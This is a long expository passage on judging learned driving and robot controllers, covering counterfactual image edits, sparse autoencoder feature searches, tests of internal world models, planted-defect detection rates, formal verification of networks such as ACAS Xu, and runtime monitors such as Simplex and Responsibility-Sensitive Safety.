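A counterfactual image edit changes one thing in the camera image and keeps every other input the same, so any change in the plan must come from the edit. Gagvani and colleagues used an object detector and a language model to propose suitable edits, and an image generator to make them. They started with 1,000 scenes and produced 615 edited images, including 193 with a green light turned red and 145 with an added pedestrian.

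The researchers then took the features that responded most to edits that should make a car stop, and compared how much each feature changed after the edit with how much the planned braking changed when they strengthened the feature directly. The two changes had the same sign 61% of the time, against about 50% by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation, though the researchers call the alignment consistent. So a feature that responds to a red light doesn't necessarily make the car brake. Some features did have a clear effect, such as feature 137, which increased braking in all 64 scenes where they tested it.

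The image generator sometimes made mistakes, such as adding an oddly placed stop sign and deleting some parked cars. In another case, it added a clear stop sign, but the planned path became only slightly shorter. The researchers list this second case among the failures of their editing method, but it could be the most important result for anyone assessing the car. Assessors should discard an edit only if the picture is wrong, and should decide this before they see the new plan.

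Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, used edits for a more open-ended search. They took 210 busy scenes from nuScenes, removed the detected objects one at a time and filled each gap with a realistic background. They gave the 3,062 edited images to Alpamayo 1, a driving model from Nvidia that combines vision, language and path planning. The model generates several possible paths, so they compared the average path before and after each removal:

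shift = (1/T) × Σ ‖average position at step t after removal − average position at step t before‖

| Object removed | Number | Average shift in path |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m |

Traffic lights had a large effect for their size. Removing a red light shifted the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. This difference is roughly what one would hope for, although the researchers could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. Oddly, the most influential object in one scene was a tennis racket, and in another, a pedestrian who had already crossed had more influence than one stepping into the car's path.

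These oddities may not be shortcuts. Panda and colleagues ran the experiment three times with different random seeds, and only about 40% of the objects ranked in the top three stayed there. They also do not report how much the average path varies when the model is rerun on the same unedited picture, so readers cannot tell whether the tennis racket's effect was larger than chance variation. The model received a single still image from the front camera, with the other cameras blanked out, which made it harder to determine which way a pedestrian was walking. Larger objects also tended to have larger effects, perhaps partly because removing them means repainting more of the picture. Repainting an equally large patch of empty road would help to check this.

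Removing one object at a time can also miss a dependence. If a junction has two red lights, the car may still stop when either one is removed, so neither appears to matter. The engineer would have to remove both to see whether the car relies on them.

Their attempt to trace the edits through the model also raises a problem for feature searches. Alpamayo 1's language model passes information to a separate part that plans the path. In about 17% of cases, removing an object barely changed the activity at the main handover point between the two but still had an above-median effect on how close the model's best path came to the human driver's. Some of these effects may be random. If they are real, an engineer who searched only there would miss them.

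### Memorized scenes

A network can also use a whole scene as a shortcut. A car that had memorized a particular junction might stop there without recognizing the stop sign, then fail to stop at a similar junction in another town.

Swann and colleagues looked for this in robots, using recordings of many tasks. They call a feature "general" if it responds to the same kind of event, such as grasping an object, in many recordings, and "memorized" if it responds to one scene or a narrow variant of a task. A memorized feature usually appears in few recordings and stays active for much of each one. The researchers labelled 15 features of each kind by hand for each main dataset and used them to train a simple classifier. The classifier then sorted the remaining features by how often, how long and how strongly they were active.

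The classifier labelled 97.4% of the features as memorized in a version of the robot model π0.5 trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and 89.2% in a version trained on DROID, a much more varied set of real recordings. This fits the earlier finding that π0.5 would reach for an object's old position after someone had moved the object.

The percentages depend on 30 hand-labelled examples per dataset, and the researchers left out any feature whose meaning was unclear. They recommend comparing models instead of relying on the absolute figures, and *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since used the same measurements to compare other robot models. The method also mislabels general features as memorized when they respond to rare events. This would be a serious weakness in driving, because a useful feature for ambulances, or for people lying in the road, would appear in few recordings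 and could be mislabelled.

Interventions on the features confirmed some of their names. When the researchers strengthened a feature for lining up the gripper above an object, the simulated robot hovered over the object without picking it up. Strengthening a feature for carrying made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, where in one case it pushed the basket out of the way. But many features with equally clear meanings had little or unpredictable effect, so an engineer cannot assume that a clearly named feature can be used to control the robot.

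### After finding a shortcut

If closed-loop tests confirm that a car's network identifies red lights partly by whether the car ahead is stopping, the developer can retrain the network, ablate the feature, restrict where the car drives or add a monitor.

The most thorough repair is to retrain the network with added scenes in which the two cues disagree, such as a red light with no car ahead or a green light with a stationary car in front. The robot results suggest that more varied data helps, although π0.5's features were still mostly memorized after training on DROID. The network may also replace one shortcut with another, such as relying on cross traffic instead of the car ahead. After retraining, the developer has to repeat the search and can no longer rely fully on the old driving record.

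Ablation takes minutes and leaves the rest of the network alone, but the feature may have a legitimate use as well. Feature 58 responds to a car ahead, so switching it off completely could make GTRS worse at avoiding collisions. In a model with separate scores, engineers could remove the feature's influence only on the traffic-light score. They should also avoid running the whole car on rebuilt activity, which lowered the score of GTRS before anyone had switched anything off. It is safer to subtract the one feature from the original activity:

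x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

Even after a feature is ablated, the network may encode the same information in other features. I would use ablation mainly to diagnose a shortcut, and accept it as a repair only after the altered network has passed the same closed-loop tests as a new network.

If cars are already on the road, the developer can immediately restrict their operational design domain, for example by keeping them off routes with traffic lights. This makes the service less useful, and roadworks on a permitted route may still have temporary lights. The network may also use the same shortcut elsewhere, perhaps at level crossings, where the car could follow another through the warning lights and onto the tracks.

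A monitor could detect traffic lights separately and brake if the planned path crosses a stop line on red. But like any fallback, it may share the network's blind spots, and its false alarms can cause crashes. Swann and colleagues suggest a different monitor that would warn the user when a robot is relying on memorized features. But on a new street, where a car is least familiar with its surroundings, its memorized features might stay inactive, and the monitor would give no warning.

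For a fleet already in service, the best order is probably to restrict the domain first, add a monitor if a reliable one exists, and lift the restriction only after retraining. The scenes that exposed the shortcut should go into the permanent test set, but the final check has to use new scenes, because developers will have tuned the repair to the old ones.

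## Judging what inspection of a network can establish

Probes and feature searches mostly examine one fact at a time, so a network can pass many such tests even if the facts it encodes don't fit together. A taxi driver who recognizes every junction but is wrong about which streets connect them can drive her usual routes but will get lost when a road is closed. An assessor needs to know whether inspection would reveal a problem like this, and how often it misses problems in general.

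### A street map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network's map is coherent. They trained language models to predict the next turn in journeys through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each journey as an origin and a destination, followed by a list of turns.

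Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, but legality is a weak test. The researchers give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

The researchers therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns should be possible afterwards. If the routes lead to different places, some sequence of turns should be possible after one but not the other. In the table, 1 is a perfect score on either rule. The last two columns give the share of journeys that stayed valid when the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

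| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same place, same continuations | Different places, different continuations | 10% of turns replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with street lengths varied | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

The first model's routes were the shortest possible 97% of the time when there were no detours. Replacing 1% of its turns reduced the share of valid journeys from 99% to 69%. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, they got streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a much better map, so occasional errors did not seem to explain the result.

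In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reach a different conclusion about the random-walk model. They found an accurate map inside it, from which they could identify 99.6% of intersections at least 90% of the time. When they changed the encoded position to a different intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new one. The model fails because it loses track of its position. The activity patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and on long journeys, far from the destination, the signal for the current position weakens until another intersection's pattern can replace it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

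This matters to an engineer, because a bad map and a poor sense of position need different repairs, but it is less reassuring to an assessor. Under the harshest detours, the model with the accurate map still made an illegal turn on 25.6% of journeys. A smaller model scored almost the same for identifying intersections, but completed 77.5% of these journeys, compared with 63.1% for the larger one. An assessor who inspected only the maps would have passed both models and missed the difference in completion rates.

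Beckmann and colleagues also do not vindicate the two models trained on efficient routes. They could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections in those models. Recorded human driving probably resembles efficient routes more than it resembles random walks.

These tests need a complete list of places and legal moves, which nobody has for real traffic. Engineers can still apply the idea by bringing a simulated car to the same position and speed in the same traffic by two routes. If the car brakes for a pedestrian after one route but not the other, the network's representation of the situation depends on the route taken, which should not matter.

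### What a model assumes when it learns a new task

In a follow-up, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a model assumes when it has to learn something new from a few examples. They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should be easy for a network that has learned Newton's law:

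F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

The network's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted them and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law of gravitation.

In Othello, models tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. A driving network might similarly merge an empty road with one where a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, because in most recordings the driver carries on in both cases. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the Manhattan model, where it was useful because the model's next turn was still legal when it confused two intersections with the same legal turns. The grouping becomes dangerous when two situations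 look equivalent now but require different actions a second later.

The follow-up method changes the network by training it further, so a bad result does not prove that the original controller lacks the knowledge. The method is most useful to a developer who is about to retrain a controller for a new city and wants to know what will carry over.

### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This result does not by itself prove that a learned driving controller understands the road.

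The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent. Every state must be reachable from every other, the probabilities must not change over time, and the agent must have at least two actions to choose from. It must always act the same way given the same history and goal. It also has to handle goals made of up to n steps in sequence, with a chance of success at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices then determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

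√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.11 for an event with a probability of 0.5. For an event with a probability of 0.001, it is about 0.007, nearly seven times the probability. The agent could therefore treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible without violating the theorem. Assessors worry about such rare events, for example a child running out from behind a van.

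Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. That removes two of the objections to applying it to cars, but most driving networks are not general agents in this sense, because they accept a few route instructions, such as "turn left", instead of long sequences of arbitrary goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes reveal nothing about these probabilities. A network trained to copy a few seconds of human driving falls between these two cases, and the theorem doesn't establish what it must represent about the world.

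Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't make the model readable. To recover the probabilities, researchers have the agent choose between pairs of goals and infer from its choices which goal is easier to achieve. This requires a known list of states, which nobody could write for a street full of traffic. The method also doesn't show where the network's activity encodes these probabilities or whether the agent uses them to plan. Richens and colleagues tested it in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions, where it worked well even though their agents failed completely at some goals.

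### Plausible features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of states, but they can produce convincing features from a network that has learned nothing. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Another language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then used it to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the explanations predicted activity about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

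Features from random copies tended to respond to a single word or word fragment, whereas those from trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. A random network still passes on patterns in its input, and an autoencoder can find them. It might similarly find a feature for red patches in a driving network that has never learned to stop. Feature searches therefore need to be compared with results from an untrained copy, as probes do.

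An autoencoder can also miss most of what a network encodes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activity created from 3,200 known features, some common and others very rare. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in that activity, which would normally look respectable, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features each time like the autoencoders in the driving studies, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

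Real networks may be easier or harder to search than this artificial test case, but the pattern is worrying for driving. If a search missed a rare feature, such as one that detects people lying in the road, nothing in the results would reveal the omission.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary autoencoders on real language models with versions whose features were partly or wholly random. They report an interpretability score of 0.87 for these versions and 0.90 for the ordinary ones. One version could turn its features by up to 37 degrees from their random starting directions, so some learning was possible, which slightly weakens the comparison. The result still shows that a high score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

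### Google DeepMind's results and the replies

A more practical test of autoencoders is whether they help people do something they otherwise could not. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using them to detect harmful intent in chatbot requests, including kinds of request that differed from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes worked better and took little compute. The team decided to give lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders.

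Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks, including spotting spurious correlations. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe wanting the autoencoders to perform better, but being repeatedly misled by promising results that vanished once they looked hard for a good simple alternative.

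*Position* (2025) replies that the negative results concern concepts researchers already had in mind, whereas autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought of. This seems right for known concepts, so an engineer who wants to know whether a network encodes a pedestrian's path should fit a probe. But a feature search on GTRS suggested that a car ahead might affect its traffic-light score, which nobody had asked about before.

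The reply is less convincing on spurious correlations, because finding them is a kind of discovery and simpler methods did it equally well. In a fair test for driving, two teams would examine the same network for the same number of hours, one using an autoencoder and the other using probes and a simulator. The test would compare how many spurious correlations each team correctly identified.

### Driving models that explain themselves

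Some driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a path, for example "stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". If the path depended on this text, an assessor could simply read the text. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four models by editing the text while leaving the camera images unchanged. One kind of edit changed the written decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".

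The table shows how far the path moved on average, in metres. For the text edits, the researchers subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. They tested ORION on a different set of scenes from the other three.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision changed | Camera images blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
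| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA reacted more to losing its text than to having the decision in it changed. ORION barely reacted to the changed decision, which is less surprising because its planner receives a separate internal summary instead of the written words. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning. The changed decision moved the end of its path by 2.09 metres on average, which could put a car partly in the next lane. The researchers consider this response weak because it was only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, but blanking the cameras is a drastic change to compare it with.

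Alpamayo-1.5's unedited paths went in the direction the text stated in 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1's did so in 59 of 121, about what chance would produce. Some mismatches may come from the measurement, which used only the side on which the path ended. A car that nudges left around a parked lorry could still end up to the right if the road bends that way.

In 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset, AutoVLA went in the direction it had stated, even though changing the stated decision had little effect on its path. Presumably the text and the path agree without one causing the other, because both come from the same picture of the scene. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) similarly argues that, for robots, agreement between reasoning and action is necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning.

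In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had given as its reason for acting. The model's new text no longer mentioned the object, but its new path did not always follow that text. A reader who saw only the text would have thought the model had adapted correctly.

A driving model's written reasoning is therefore much weaker evidence than the logs from Tempe, which recorded classifications that Uber's planner used. It may be a good clue about what to test next, but an investigator shouldn't accept it as an explanation for a crash until interventions show that the car's path depends on it.

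### A safety test or a debugging aid

People who expect inspection to become a safety test can cite the Manhattan model. Beckmann and colleagues traced its illegal turns to a specific mechanism, reduced them by strengthening one signal, and found that their measure of encoded position closely tracked performance during training. If engineers could do the same for a self-driving car, they might detect a weakness before it caused a crash and test whether a repair had fixed the cause.

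Sceptics think inspection will remain a way to generate ideas for debugging, because the Manhattan model is an unusually easy case. Its world has a few thousand places, fixed rules and a correct answer to every question, so the researchers could check everything they found. On real networks, simple methods repeatedly come to match sophisticated ones, and researchers must redo much of the work after every retraining.

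For now, the sceptics have the better argument about autonomous driving. That could change even if no one fully understands a network, because a safety test, like a medical screening test, only has to find dangerous faults at a known rate.

### Found defects and clean inspections

If inspection finds that a self-driving car recognizes red lights partly by whether the car ahead is stopping, and the car then runs a red light in simulation with no car ahead, that is strong evidence against releasing it. One confirmed failure disproves a claim that the car reliably obeys traffic lights. It also suggests that the training data may have taught the network other shortcuts.

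An inspection that finds no serious defects is much weaker evidence than one that finds some, because the network may have none or the method may be bad at finding them. Skilled inspectors and months of work don't help much if nobody knows how often such inspections find the defects that exist. Assessors need to know the method's detection rate, the share of serious defects it finds, to calculate how far a clean result should lower their estimate of the risk. If they don't know that rate, they should give a clean result little weight.

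### Planting defects to measure the detection rate

Software engineers have long planted bugs in programs to estimate how many real ones their tests miss. Developers can do the same with a learned controller if one team plants the defects and another looks for them.

The first team trains copies of the controller on altered data. For example, it could remove most recordings of obstructions without cones, so that the network learns to steer around cones instead of obstructions. It then checks in a closed-loop simulator that each copy has the intended defect, since training may not have produced it. It mixes these copies with unaltered ones and gives them to the inspectors without telling them how many are defective or what to look for. The inspectors get the same tools and time as in a real inspection and have to name the defect rather than just call the network suspicious.

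If the inspectors find the planted defect in 14 of 20 copies, the detection rate is 70%, but with so few copies the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 95%, they would have to test 59 copies and find the defect in every one. Training that many large networks is expensive, though the first team could save money by starting from one trained network and training each copy only a little further. The unaltered copies show how often the inspectors report defects that further tests fail to confirm.

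A third team should look for the same defects with ordinary closed-loop tests. If testing finds 15 of the 20 and inspection finds 14, and 12 of these are the same, together they find 17, only two more than testing alone. Whoever pays for inspection can then decide whether finding those two is worth the cost.

The planted defects also need to vary in how often they affect the network's behavior. A shortcut that affects every junction leaves a strong trace in the network's activity, while one that affects only people in wheelchairs might be nearly undetectable with a sparse autoencoder. Inspectors should report separate detection rates for common and rare defects, because a single average would hide how often they miss the rare ones.

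Planted defects may still be easier to find than natural ones, because somebody had to think of them first. A partial remedy is to include old versions of the controller whose faults were discovered only later, on the road or in testing, and to use inspectors who have never heard of those faults. There will usually be too few such faults for a precise estimate, but if inspectors find most of the planted defects and hardly any of the old faults, the assessor should not rely on the detection rate for planted defects.

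## Limiting behaviour with proofs and runtime monitors

Because inspection can miss serious defects, engineers also limit what a learned controller can do, for example by capping an insulin pump's dose. They can prove before release that the network never produces certain outputs, or add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the controller during operation and can override it or trigger a fallback.

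### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. ACAS Xu, a newer system for unmanned aircraft, advises the aircraft which way to turn. Its developers stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. They therefore tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes.

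Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses among the 45 networks based on its previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will lose vertical separation.

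An earlier approach to certification included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of tests can cover every combination of five continuous quantities. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, instead tried to prove statements of the form

for every input x in a region X, the network's output N(x) has property P

Their solver searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates the property. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

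| Position of the other aircraft | Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly ahead (two versions) | Advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 11 hours |
| Near, approaching from the left | Advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| Distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 of 45, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
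| Far above or below, after "weak left" | Advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Far above or below | Advice is never a strong turn | No answer | Ran out of time |

The counterexample was an input for which the network's output differed from the original table's. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

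A counterexample can also show that the requirement was wrong. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" could get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and slow, and found that it could in 35 of 36 networks. People later judged this acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. If a requirement is too weak to prevent accidents and the network satisfies it, a solver can't detect the problem.

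Even a complete set of proofs about the advice would not prove that aircraft following it avoid each other, because that also depends on how the aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left proving this for later work. Their program rounded its numbers, so they did not claim that its results were strictly guaranteed.

### How a solver covers every input

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units that output max(0, x), which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. If the solver fixes which units output zero, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many for the solver to try.

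Modern solvers calculate bounds instead and divide the problem only where the bounds are too loose. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term is at most 1, so y is at most 2, which does not prove the property. The bound is loose because it allows both terms to equal 1 at once, which is impossible. So the solver splits the inputs into two cases. If x is positive or zero, the second term is zero and y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is zero and y is again at most 1. These two short calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

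Each split can double the number of cases, so a good solver needs to make few splits. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine the rest.

### What current verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that compares verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 adjustable numbers each, are now one of the smaller benchmarks, and the organizers allow 116 seconds for each property.

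The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million adjustable numbers. Some of the verification problems set for it let only a single pixel vary, so solving them doesn't show that a driving model of similar size could be verified. Much smaller classifiers can be harder to verify if every pixel may vary. One of the organizers took six networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs.

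Networks trained this way can also be much less accurate. One of the six classified only 57% of a standard set of small pictures correctly, while ordinary networks classify well over 90% correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that network's answer stable for 35% of the pictures. A carmaker would be unwise to accept that loss of accuracy to get a proof.

Verifiers make mistakes too. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for a new tool with a bug. The second-placed tool had none, although its developers had an AI system write it over two months. Even that tool may have given false proofs, because the organizers usually don't know the right answer and notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a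 developer who relies on a proof should get it from at least two tools built by different teams.

These tools suit controllers with a few meaningful inputs. Some of the competition's problems include the physics of the controlled system, described by two to six numbers, and the task is to determine whether a system that starts in a safe state always stays in one. An insulin pump's network might take a dozen or so numbers, such as recent blood sugar readings and the insulin still active in the body. Its manufacturer could try to prove that the network never triggers extra insulin when the reading is below 3.9 mmol/L and falling. But the proof would cover only the network's response to the reading, so a faulty sensor could still cause an overdose.

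### Camera images

The junction model's camera picture consists of 786,432 numbers, with three colour values for each pixel. An input this large makes proof difficult. To prove that the car brakes whenever a pedestrian is ahead, an engineer also has to state "a pedestrian is ahead" as a condition on those numbers. For ACAS Xu, "the other aircraft is near" means that one input is below some value. Nobody can write a comparable condition on pixels that covers people in raincoats, people behind parked cars and people lying in the road, but excludes statues and posters. A program that could reliably tell these pictures apart would do the same job as the perception system that the engineer wants to verify.

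Researchers therefore usually prove something narrower, such as that a classifier's answer stays the same when every pixel in one photograph changes slightly. This offers some protection against sensor noise, but it does not cover a pedestrian in the photograph standing one step further to the left, because that would change thousands of pixels by large amounts. One set of problems in the competition includes camera movement, but the examples that Ladner and colleagues give are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees, which the vibration of a moving car would presumably exceed.

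A cleverer approach is to put an image generator in front of the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a generator takes the distance to a car ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the corresponding picture. A second network then estimates the distance from that picture. If engineers treat the two networks as one, they again have only five inputs, and they can try to prove that the estimate is always close to the true distance. Another example does the same for an aircraft steering along a taxiway.

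The proof then covers only the pictures that the generator can draw, which in the first example are at most 64 pixels wide. If the generator never draws a car against low sun, the proof doesn't apply to that case. Someone also has to check that a generator asked for a car 20 metres away draws one at that distance. A solver can't do this, because it requires comparing the pictures with the world.

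### A simple fallback for an untrusted controller

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach for now and recommends enforcing verified limits while the system runs. The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. An unverified learned controller normally has control. Engineers verify a simpler fallback controller and a monitor that selects between the two controllers many times a second.

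The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent the accident. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and has a monitor that checks its surroundings ten times a second.

stopping distance = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 m

distance covered before the next check = 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m

The monitor should therefore apply the brakes if a fixed obstacle is 1.2 metres away or less. If the obstacle is further away, the network can output any command for the next tenth of a second and the robot can still stop in time. The engineers need to know the robot's top speed, its braking on that floor and the true distance to the obstacle, but not how the network works.

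*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes a gentler version, which adjusts the controller's command instead of switching to another controller. In a common form, it replaces the network's command uₙ with the closest safe one:

u = the safe command for which ‖u − uₙ‖ is smallest

An insulin pump's dose cap is a simple example, because the safe dose closest to an excessive one is the cap itself.

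In aviation, the standards organization ASTM International sets out this approach in its standard F3269. The 2017 edition covered drones whose software is too complex to verify in the usual way, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally. An aircraft that follows the standard still needs approval from the aviation authority.

Some fallbacks are themselves too complex to verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the fallback's behaviour during operation instead. Such a system can save the last plan that passed the check and carry it out if a new one fails. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 fighters and occasionally output unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Such a proof depends on a good model of how the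 aircraft fly, which aviation engineers have, but nobody has an equally good model of how pedestrians walk.

Many driving systems use a person as the fallback, which works only if she is paying attention.

### A safe following distance

A monitor for a car needs a rule for when to intervene. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that under RSS, a car may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits as long as it keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. If the gap becomes too small, the car must carry out a fixed "proper response", in this case braking.

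The safe distance is the gap that prevents a collision even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can and the car behind speeds up until it reacts. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at no more than B. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

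d = 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² + 21.5² / 8 − 20² / 16

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 m

If the gap is at least 43 metres and these assumptions hold, the rear car cannot hit the front car, whatever the rear car's network does before the monitor intervenes.

Now suppose the true gap is 35 metres but the sensors overestimate it by 10 metres. The monitor receives a gap of 45 metres and doesn't intervene, because the rule appears to be satisfied. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 metres, which leaves the rear car 60 metres. The rear car needs 68 metres, so it is still moving when it reaches the front car:

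impact speed = √(2 × 4 × 8.2) ≈ 8 m/s

That is about 29 km/h. The rule is quite cautious, so such an error would not always cause a crash. If the rear car also braked at 8 m/s², it would need a gap of only 14 metres. But the proof covers only the braking the car can guarantee, and at 35 metres it no longer applies.

Engineers can allow for sensor errors by increasing the required distance, as *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) suggests. Adding 10 metres would cover the error in this example, but the car would follow 2.7 seconds behind the one in front instead of 2.2, and other drivers would cut in more often. Slippery roads require a much larger increase. If the rear car could guarantee only 2 m/s² of braking while the front car might be on dry tarmac, the safe distance would be 101 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that people are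 unlikely to want a car that always allows for the worst case. It instead proposes dividing the operational design domain into small regions, such as icy hills and flat dry roads, and proving safety separately for each, though the car must then detect which region it is in.

Extra distance doesn't help if the sensors miss the other vehicle completely. *Vision Zero* (2019), which argues that RSS could eliminate road accidents, concedes that sensing errors, hardware failures and software bugs could still cause them. RSS also aims to ensure that a car doesn't cause an accident, which is weaker than ensuring that it is never in one. This distinction helps courts decide liability more than it protects passengers. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) gives the example of another driver recklessly cutting in, for which the automated car would not be responsible.

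RSS needs the position and speed of every nearby vehicle, but an end-to-end model may output only a path, so the monitor needs its own perception system, which will probably also contain a neural network. The monitor still makes the problem smaller, because engineers have to show that this network measures distances accurately enough, rather than that the end-to-end model drives well in every situation. Engineers can also use RSS to identify which measurements matter. For example, if the perception system misses an object 50 metres from the road, the car doesn't need to do anything differently.

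### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting failures

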